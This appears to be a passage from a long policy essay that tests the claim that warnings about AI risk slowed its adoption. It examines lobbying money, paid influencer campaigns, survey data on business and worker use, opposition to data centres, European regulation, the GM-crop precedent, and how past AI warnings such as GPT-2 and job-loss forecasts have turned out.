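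Both sides obscure where some of their money comes from or whom it serves. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* points out that Public First Action presented itself as an opponent of "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion. Transformer has no obvious reason to criticise Public First, since its publisher, the Tarbell Center, is an Open Philanthropy grantee.

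OpenAI denies any corporate link to Leading the Future and says that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. Obsolete gives reasons to doubt that the two are so separate. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, helped to set the group up, though he says he is not involved in its day-to-day decisions. The director of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, but the company denied this too. After the Bores race, some OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the connection that Greg Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million.

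### What the election money bought

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

After that, the industry's group became much more careful. It had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October, Bot Mutiny reports, although it still had $34 million in cash. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Many of Leading the Future's 41 winners were in safe seats, which makes that total less impressive. In South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, and she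 lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, presumably counting only those who got help in the general election.

These results suggest that a campaign's budget is not a reliable measure of its influence. The industry-backed Leading the Future announced commitments of $140 million, yet the public was still hostile to AI going into the election. Accusers therefore need more than a list of grants to show that philanthropists' money turned the public against AI.

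The comparison is imperfect, because a super PAC mostly tries to influence legislators and can succeed without persuading the public. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A group that wants Congress to do nothing therefore needs to win over only a minority of senators.

Public First's spending fits Sacks's theory that Anthropic pays for regulation that would protect it. It also fits the simpler theory that Amodei thinks AI is dangerous and wants lawmakers who agree. Both theories predict the same donation, so the donation isn't evidence for one over the other.

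### Paid influencers and invented activists

In May 2026 WIRED revealed that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to promote the American AI industry. This campaign comes closer to astroturf than anything in the records on the safety side. The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of it when a marketing agency offered her money to take part.

The campaign ran in two stages. Lifestyle influencers first praised American innovation, and then agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's AI as a threat. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian account of the WIRED article, describes a suggested script in which the speaker has just learned that China is trying to overtake America in AI, and that if it succeeds, it might get her and her children's data and take American jobs. An Instagram post from the first stage, by an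 influencer with 1.4 million followers, was labelled as an advertisement but did not name the sponsor. She later edited it to mention Build American AI.

The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, adds that the agencies looked for "left-of-center" influencers with female audiences interested in family and lifestyle. Viewers could easily have thought that a mother in such a video was voicing her own worry.

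The script is closer than most extinction warnings to the FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt) that IBM's salesmen spread. It describes a vague danger, targets a competitor, and presents supporting the sponsor's side as the remedy. It is a paid attempt to frighten people by the side that complains of fear-mongering, though it isn't necessarily false, since Chinese firms do compete for data and jobs.

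Build American AI also advertises a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that the group spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on online advertisements to recruit them, or about a dollar a name. Those who signed up presumably liked the message, but the advertisements asked them to help "beat China" and keep jobs at home, not what they thought of AI regulation.

In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston allege that Build American AI is connected to two accounts on X. "Doomers are dumb" mocked critics of AI, while "Jonathan Doomer" claimed to have quit his job to warn people about AI. "Doomers are dumb" appeared ten days after the group filed its incorporation papers. Both accounts began posting about AI on the same day in October 2025, around the time the group started to campaign in public. According to Obsolete, "Jonathan Doomer"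 answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away.

If the connection is right, people close to the industry were manufacturing alarm about AI to make its critics look dangerous. The matching dates suggest a connection, but they don't establish who wrote or approved the posts. Johnston also runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies' conduct. He and Lorenz wrote that the super PAC was "linked" to the accounts. Others have been less careful, and The Tech Oversight Project's headline stated the super PAC's guilt as fact: *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*.

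In November, Model Republic, the Midas Project's publication, reported a second influencer operation. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced tracking links in posts by more than 80 people on X to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays per click or action. At least two dozen of the firm's campaigns were about AI. Most attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", defended chip sales to China, or argued against regulation. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. Most posts did not disclose that anyone had paid for them.

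The links are good evidence of an organised campaign, but not of who ordered it. One post named Build American AI as its sponsor, and some campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council's sister group. Several campaigns would have helped Nvidia, but *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) reports no conclusive link to the company. A company can benefit from a campaign without having paid for it, and the same caution applies to Anthropic when a frightened researcher makes its products look powerful.

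### China and local opposition to data centres

Trump said that the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) provides the best evidence of Chinese involvement. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators wrote their instructions in Chinese and posed as Americans. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, which they posted on X next to links to real news stories.

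Most of the posts OpenAI identified got little or no engagement, and it gave the operation the lowest rating on a scale of how far such operations spread. OpenAI also found that the operation did not seem to have changed public opinion. This is more believable than a finding of great influence would have been, because OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if people thought that opposition to them was foreign. The operators were also copying a complaint that Americans already had.

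OpenAI's report is about fake accounts. It contains no evidence that China or anyone else abroad paid local campaigners. Anyone making that claim would need bank records, grant documents or testimony from a recipient.

The money behind local opposition to data centres is generally hard to trace, because Federal Election Commission filings cover only federal elections and neighbours who object to a building permit usually file nothing. National organisations do help. In December 2025 Food & Water Watch, an American environmental group, led more than 230 organisations in asking Congress for a moratorium on new data centres. Such groups have donors and paid staff, but many campaigned about water and energy long before the AI boom.

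Secret ballots are a better test of whether residents' opposition is sincere, because a sponsor can't see how anyone votes. In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, a Californian city of 62,000 people, supported a permanent ban on data centres. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit. Outside money may have helped to put some of these measures on the ballot or advertise them, but residents still chose how to vote.

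## Whether AI deployment has slowed, and why

People who say fear has slowed AI assume there was a slowdown. That is hard to establish, because people and firms keep using AI more and technology companies keep spending more on it.

### Use and spending

OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. These are the company's own worldwide figures, so they are weak evidence on whether warnings have discouraged Americans from using AI.

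The Census Bureau has better American figures. Every two weeks it asks a sample of firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Between 17% and 20% said yes from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's summary of a working paper from another federal agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA).

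Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out a shop owner who drafts emails with a chatbot. It now asks about any business function, so the new figures can't be compared directly with the old ones. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, found that use as measured by the old question grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. That works out at a rise from about 6% of firms to just under 10%.

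Allen also compares three surveys from the end of 2025 whose results look contradictory.

| What the survey measured | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | December 2025 | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |

Most of the gap comes from firm size. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, and the first survey counts every firm equally. Large firms use AI more and employ most of the workforce, so surveys that count workers give much higher figures. People can therefore quote 18% to argue that AI has barely spread or 78% to argue the reverse.

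Some evidence suggests that AI use stalled in late 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimates from the Census data that use, weighted by employment, fell by a percentage point to 11%. In a survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues, the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. Ramp, a financial technology company, found that use among American firms leveled off after reaching 40% early in the year.

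The stall ended even though the warnings continued. In November 2025, the survey behind Allen's 41% recorded the fastest quarterly growth in AI use at work since the survey began in 2024, and the Census figure rose the following spring.

Adoption figures could also hide a slowdown in how deeply firms use AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that, of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI in August 2026, up from 56% in 2024, but only 15% had fully built it into their core operations. These owners are not typical, but the Census data also show limited use. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

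Investment shows no sign of slowing. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Much of this pays for data centres and their chips. These totals don't fit Huang's claim that pessimism drives away investment, although he was partly talking about investment in making AI safer, which these totals don't separate out.

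Investors also have a financial reason to hesitate, unrelated to fears that AI is dangerous. Mint cites an estimate by the bank JPMorgan Chase that technology companies will need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify what they plan to spend by 2030. When the article appeared, AI revenue was about $50 billion a year.

### Growth that could have been faster

Rising adoption figures do not refute the accusation, because adoption might have risen faster without the warnings. Suppose the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 21% in half a year, but would have reached 25% without them. Fear would then have lowered the share by four percentage points. Nobody can observe the 25%, so the best anyone can do is find something to compare the real figure with.

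The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and the BEA paper compares their answers with what happened. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

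The shortfall in 2023 came soon after the first wave of extinction warnings, which fits the accusation. But ChatGPT was less than a year old, and firms may simply have misjudged how quickly they could put it to work. If the warnings had caused the shortfall, it should have continued as they intensified, but it disappeared. However, comparing firms' plans with their actual use would miss any manager who was already frightened by late 2025, because she would not have planned to use AI and her firm would count as having met its plan.

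Another comparison is with the internet, which Americans adopted more slowly than generative AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet took about two years from its commercial opening to reach 20%. This comparison favors AI somewhat, because people already had the computers and phones they needed and could use a chatbot for free. Neither comparison shows a slowdown, but a drop of a few percentage points in adoption would be too small to show up in either.

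### What firms and workers give as their reasons

From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms that did not plan to use AI in the next six months why they didn't. Smith reports North Carolina's results, which closely track the national ones, in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*. The Census Bureau had asked a similar question nationally two years earlier.

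| Reason for not planning to use AI | US firms, December 2023 to February 2024 | North Carolina firms, November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 80.9% | About 63% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 7.3% | About 22% |
| Privacy or security | 6.6% | About 22% |
| Cost | 4.1% | About 7% |
| Lack of skilled workers | 2.9% | About 6% |

In both surveys, by far the most common answer was that the business had no use for AI. In the earlier survey, only 2.8% mentioned bias and 1.2% mentioned laws that prevent or restrict the use of AI. That survey began about six months after the heads of the leading laboratories signed the Statement on AI Risk.

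The apparent rise in worry about privacy and security is the best support for the accusers in these data. Part of the rise may come from the wider question, or from comparing one state with the whole country. Some of the worry may also be real and sensible. In May 2023 Samsung restricted the use of chatbots after its engineers had pasted confidential code into ChatGPT, and hearing about such an incident can make a firm careful even without forecasts of human extinction.

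The surveys have weaknesses. Only about 10% of firms responded to the recent one, although that was still around 117,000 businesses, according to a summary of the same research by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026). The earlier survey's list of reasons didn't include job losses or catastrophe, so a manager who worried about either would have had to choose "other", the answer 4.5% gave.

Workers mention risk much more often than firms do. Nearly half of American workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or concerns about data privacy and security, according to a Gallup survey reported in *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026). Some also fear that AI will replace them. *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, in Material Handling & Logistics, reports on a survey of small-business workers in which 47% named privacy or security as a barrier and 41% said it was unclear how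 AI applied to their business.

Outside work, the most common reason for not using AI is again a lack of need. Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* found that 22% of American adults never used AI. Of these, 48% had not found a use for it, 37% did not trust it, and 29% were concerned about its broader effect on society. Pew Research Center (2026) also lists lack of interest and concerns about privacy and accuracy among the common reasons for avoiding chatbots.

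Europeans give similar answers. In Spain, 67.1% of people who had not recently used generative AI told the national statistics office, INE, that they had no need for it, and 43.8% cited privacy, security or protection. Spain's options resemble those in the survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. EIGE's *Individuals* (2026) reproduces Eurostat's list, which combines "privacy, security, or safety" in a single answer and so doesn't distinguish people worried about leaked passwords from people worried about AI turning against humans.

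### The most that fear could account for

These answers provide a rough upper limit on how much fear has reduced AI adoption. Suppose 22% of firms use AI, slightly more than in the second quarter of 2026, and let *s* be the share of the other 78% that don't use it mainly because of risk or ethics. If all of those firms would otherwise have adopted AI, fear has lowered the adoption rate by 78 × *s* percentage points.

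In the North Carolina survey, 22% of non-adopters cited privacy and security. Since 78% of firms don't use AI, fear could have lowered adoption by at most about 17 percentage points (78 × 0.22). Without that fear, up to 39% of firms might be using AI instead of 22%. The earlier national survey gives a much lower limit of about 7 points, because at most 9.4% of non-adopters cited privacy, security or bias.

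The same calculation works for people. If 41% of workers use generative AI, 59% do not.

| Group | Share not using AI | Share of those naming a risk | Most that fear could account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, using the 2023–24 reasons | 78% | 9.4% (privacy, security or bias) | 7 points |
| Firms, using the 2025–26 reasons | 78% | 22% (privacy or security) | 17 points |
| Workers, using Gallup's reasons | 59% | About 50% (ethics, privacy or security) | 30 points |
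| Adults, using Verasight's reasons | 22% | 29% (effect on society) | 6 points |

These limits are too high because they include every firm that worried about privacy, even if the worry did not amount to fear or the firm had other reasons not to use AI. Firms could select several answers, and some must have, because the five North Carolina percentages add up to about 120%. A plumber who thinks AI is both useless and insecure would not buy it even if it became secure.

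The calculation for firms also assumes that all firms not using AI would give the same reasons as those with no plans to use it. Nationally, 56.2% of firms had no such plans and 22.2% were unsure, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Only the first group answered the question about reasons. If fear deterred no firms outside that group, the limit falls from 17 points to about 12.

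The limits could be too low because they assume that people know their reasons and report them. A manager put off by a warning about jobs, like the warnings in Merritt and colleagues' experiment, might never look into what AI could do for her firm, and so might honestly tick "not applicable". The calculation also leaves out firms that use AI but use less of it because of some worry.

Official surveys are consistent with fear of some kind having held back a substantial number of firms. The warnings that Sacks and Trump complain about could explain only a much smaller part of this, because most of the 17 points reflect concern about who can see the firm's data, which a customer might have about any online service.

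### Blocked data centres

The accusers have a stronger case on data centres, because opponents have stopped specific projects. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). The number of active opposition groups had risen from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, according to Fortune (2026).

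Politicians have followed, with state legislators filing more than 300 bills about data centres in the first six weeks of 2026. Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria, and 14 states had at least one such proposal. According to Data Center Watch, Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to ban data centres.

Four quarters like the first would add up to $520 billion of projects, a large sum even next to the technology companies' capital spending. But that figure includes projects that will be built late as well as those that will never be built. Data Center Watch's earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years, in which $18 billion of projects were blocked and $46 billion were delayed. If the proportion was the same in the first quarter of 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of that quarter's projects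 and delayed the rest.

Some of those delays had other causes. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, examined the earlier report and pointed out that permitting or changes in regulation held up many of the projects. Local groups had not opposed several of the large projects listed as blocked or cancelled. In those cases, the company had withdrawn its proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, also has an interest in making the trend look important because it sells its detailed reports.

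Data-centre developers are struggling to get electricity as well as permission to build. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated in February that 30% to 50% of the data-centre capacity due in 2026 might arrive late. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* attributes the possible delays to power supply and permitting as well as organised opposition. A six-month dispute with neighbours may not further delay a project that already has to wait two years for a grid connection.

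Even so, opponents have clearly prevented or postponed some construction. The remaining question is whether frightening messages about AI moved them to do it.

Opponents' stated objections to data centers are mostly local. Data Center Watch's earlier report lists higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Techstrong.it lists electricity demand and water for cooling among the most frequent concerns in early 2026. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune, asked who would pay for infrastructure improvements. "It doesn't go to the developer," she said of the cost. "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility."

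McAvoy's worry has some basis. PJM runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 states, mostly in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, and pays power stations to be available when demand is high. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had added about $9.3 billion to those payments for 2025–26. Customers ultimately cover such costs, so a campaigner who repeats that figure is warning people about an increase that is already in their bills.

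Objections on the record may still understate hostility to AI. A planning board generally has to decide on grounds such as traffic, noise and land use, so residents who think AI will end the world have good reason to raise those issues instead. Some opponents seem to dislike AI itself, as the polls showed.

Renewable energy projects also meet local opposition, although nobody warns that solar panels will cause human extinction. By the end of 2023, researchers at Columbia University's Sabin Center had counted nearly 400 local restrictions severe enough to block a renewable energy project. The objections included noise, views, farmland and property values. Large buildings and machines provoke this kind of resistance anyway, so AI executives' warnings do not account for all of the opposition to data centres. The warnings may have added to it, but nobody has measured how much.

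### Laws that held up a product

Warnings could also slow deployment by persuading legislators, even if customers and neighbours ignored them. The clearest test is to look for products that a law kept off the market and check whether warnings led to that law.

Several AI products have been suspended or delayed in Europe. Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, because it doubted that the company had a legal basis for collecting personal data and found no effective check on users' ages. Meta postponed the EU launch of its AI assistant from 2024 to March 2025 after the Irish regulator objected to its plan to train models on people's posts. Apple held back its AI features in the EU until April 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

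The extinction warnings of 2023 did not lead to any of these laws, since the EU adopted its data protection regulation in 2016 and the Digital Markets Act in 2022. Apple and Meta had reason to exaggerate how much the laws restricted them, because both were campaigning for looser rules.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Companies were due to comply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed most of these duties to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Any fear behind the rules was not enough to keep them on schedule. Until the duties begin, they can slow only companies that prepare for them early.

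Warnings influenced the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which legislators added after ChatGPT's release and which took effect in August 2025. Developers have to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. They do not need a regulator's permission to release a model, so any delay comes from the time this work takes.

California's SB 1047, the US bill most clearly inspired by the warnings, would have required safety precautions for models that cost more than $100 million to train, including the ability to shut them down. Hinton and Bengio supported it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores wrote, takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers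 to get approval before releasing a model. Both apply mainly to the biggest developers, although Sacks complained in 2025 that state laws were hurting start-ups.

In at least one case, warnings about AI led to a law that reduced its deployment. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025, after reports that chatbots had given vulnerable people dangerous advice. The company behind Ash, a mental health chatbot, then blocked users in the state. These warnings were about people who had already been harmed, and the law applied only to therapy in Illinois.

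AI companies have also delayed some models on their own initiative, but those delays are not cases of campaigners frightening customers.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe's rejection of genetically modified (GM) crops is an example of public opposition stopping a technology. In 1996 the British supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. They labelled it clearly, priced it below ordinary purée, and sold a lot of it.

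In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that eating GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, later judged his study flawed. By then newspapers and campaigners were writing about "Frankenstein food", and during 1999 supermarkets withdrew their GM tomato purée and promised to remove GM ingredients from their own brands.

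In June 1999 the governments of France, Italy, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals of GM crops until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no new GM crops from October 1998 to May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel concluded in 2006 that the EU had operated an undeclared moratorium.

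Approvals later resumed, but cultivation hardly did. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing crops solely for the European market, saying that consumers, farmers and politicians in much of Europe did not accept the technology. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation without having to show that a crop was dangerous, and 17 of them did so across their whole territory. In 2019 farmers grew GM crops on about 190 million hectares worldwide, of which roughly 0.1 million were in the EU, nearly all in Spain.

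European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops provides the kind of evidence that is missing for AI. Farmers in the Americas, where public attitudes differed, planted much the same seeds, which gives a fair idea of what European farmers would have grown without the opposition. Specific shops withdrew a specific product, and governments refused approvals that companies had applied for. BASF left the European GM crop market at some cost to itself and named public opposition as the reason. In 2010, the European Commission's own review of a decade of research concluded that GM plants were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones, so many of the warnings had also been exaggerated.

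Even here, fear was only one cause. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and many Europeans stopped believing officials about food. The first GM crops also mainly benefited farmers and seed companies, so shoppers gave up very little by avoiding them, whereas avoiding a chatbot means giving up a tool that may save an hour's work.

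AI as a whole does not resemble this. No popular chatbot has disappeared from a major market because customers feared it, and use has grown even as public opinion of AI has worsened. Data centres are the nearest equivalent, since elected officials are refusing permission at the public's request. So far most refusals have been local, and a developer turned away by one county can apply to the next. A series of statewide bans would remove that option and bring the United States closer to what happened in Europe.

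## How past warnings have turned out

People could eventually judge the warnings about GM food because researchers spent years measuring the danger. Some warnings about AI are now old enough for a similar check. Checking them is hard because most were only that something "could" happen, and because people who heed a warning can prevent the harm it describes. The five cases below were chosen because they are well known, not at random, so we can't use them to estimate how often warnings about AI come true.

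### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, and declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam. Three of its seven authors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic, so the warning is part of their record as forecasters.

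OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 was more modest than its reputation suggests. The company called its decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also admitted that it had chosen the sample texts by hand, that GPT-2 produced reasonable text only about half the time even on subjects common in its training data, and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

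Many researchers in the field complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, summarised these complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He rejected the first and was undecided about whether OpenAI should release the model. He estimated that another organisation would need at least a couple of months and perhaps $100,000 to copy it. Two recent graduates of Brown University published a copy six months later.

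OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019. By then, researchers at Cornell University had run a survey in which people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. Another group of researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. But after nine months, OpenAI said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far".

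The lack of misuse while OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2 model proved little, since withholding it might have prevented misuse. But no wave of fake news written by GPT-2 followed even after the full model became available for anyone to download in November.

OpenAI had also correctly predicted that the problems of large models would grow over time. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, the next model. Many were doing things OpenAI had not expected to be common, such as advertising dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. The company had limited the length of GPT-3's output because it expected propagandists to want long articles, but it found in testing that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

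Propagandists did eventually start using AI. By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations that year (OpenAI, 2024). However, OpenAI said in a separate report that none of the networks it described had attracted much engagement from real people. The Chinese accounts that campaigned against data centres in 2026 also attracted little engagement.

OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 itself were exaggerated. Its list of misuses was a fairly good forecast for later models, though propaganda has so far achieved less than OpenAI expected. Because OpenAI was so open about its doubts, the episode looks more like excessive caution than fear-mongering.

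### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He expected critics to accuse him of hype, and said they should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" The forecast period ends in May 2030, so it will be more than three years before the prediction can be fully judged.

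The early end of his range has passed without anything like those numbers. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 and 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). If unemployment were rising steadily from 4.2% in May 2025 to 10% in May 2030, it would have reached about 5.9% by November 2026. Around 10 million more Americans would have to be unemployed for the rate to reach 10%.

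The official unemployment rate may make the job market look slightly better than it is, since people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million people in a year. But counting them all as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6%, and economists think many of the missing workers retired or were immigrants affected by tighter rules.

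Recent US hiring figures are less encouraging for the optimists. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). However, a single month doesn't establish a trend. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports an average of 86,000 new jobs a month from January to October 2026, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025, when uncertainty over tariffs discouraged hiring. AI is also creating jobs for now, because builders and factories are hiring to meet demand for data centres. National totals therefore can't separate AI's effect on office work from these other influences.

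Payroll records for young workers come closer to confirming warnings of job losses. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

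The 19% is a gap between two groups, not a fall in employment. Suppose both groups started at 100 and employment among the less exposed young workers rose to 110. Employment in the exposed group would then be about 89, a loss of 11%, and the rest of the gap would be growth it missed out on. Even the full 19% is well short of half, and it covers only some occupations and a four-year age range.

AI may not be responsible for all of the gap. When the Stanford team published its first results in August 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing somewhat supports the interest-rate explanation, because American rates began rising in March 2022 and ChatGPT didn't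 appear until the end of November. But the Federal Reserve cut rates in late 2025, and the gap kept widening into 2026.

Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's own company, is among the doubters. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay in which McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory attributes this to AI being very uneven in what it can do. There is no occupation on the Labor Department's list in which Claude handles every task, and people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes.

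Company economists rarely contradict their chief executive in public, which makes the essay more believable, although Anthropic also benefits if people don't blame it for unemployment. The unemployment figures McCrory uses normally classify people by their last job, so they leave out graduates who never got a first one. Those graduates' absence would appear in the payroll study as lower employment, so McCrory and the Stanford team could both be right.

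Amodei has since changed his account more than once. In May 2026 he suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, people may become far more productive at the remaining 10%. In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In September Anthropic published three scenarios for the American job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) gave the headline figure as one in five within four years. That is a smaller share than in the original forecast, over a somewhat shorter period, but it covers all white-collar jobs rather than only entry-level ones.

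So far the forecast looks badly overstated on unemployment and partly right about who would be hurt first. It is still far more useful than Sam Altman's 2023 remark, "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop" (quoted in Garicano, *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off*). Altman gave no number or date, so nobody will ever be able to show that he was wrong.

### Biological weapons

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might supply the knowledge most people lack to carry out a large-scale biological attack. The three years ended in July 2026, and no such attack has come to light. This is only weak evidence against his warning, because few people try to make biological weapons and he was talking about what would become possible.

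Much of the worry came from written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory procedure, on which leading models were beating experts by 2025. But reading a good answer does not teach someone to keep cells alive in a dish, and a beginner may not know what to ask. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether the models' knowledge helped beginners in a real laboratory.

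In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only the internet. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of making a virus. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew which group had done better, and independent judges assessed the results, so nobody could choose a more favorable measure afterwards unnoticed.

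| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Very few people in either group completed the sequence, and the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

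Claims that mid-2025 models could turn a beginner into a competent virologist were exaggerated. The trial provides much less evidence about people who already have laboratory training, and the models have improved since. No comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared.

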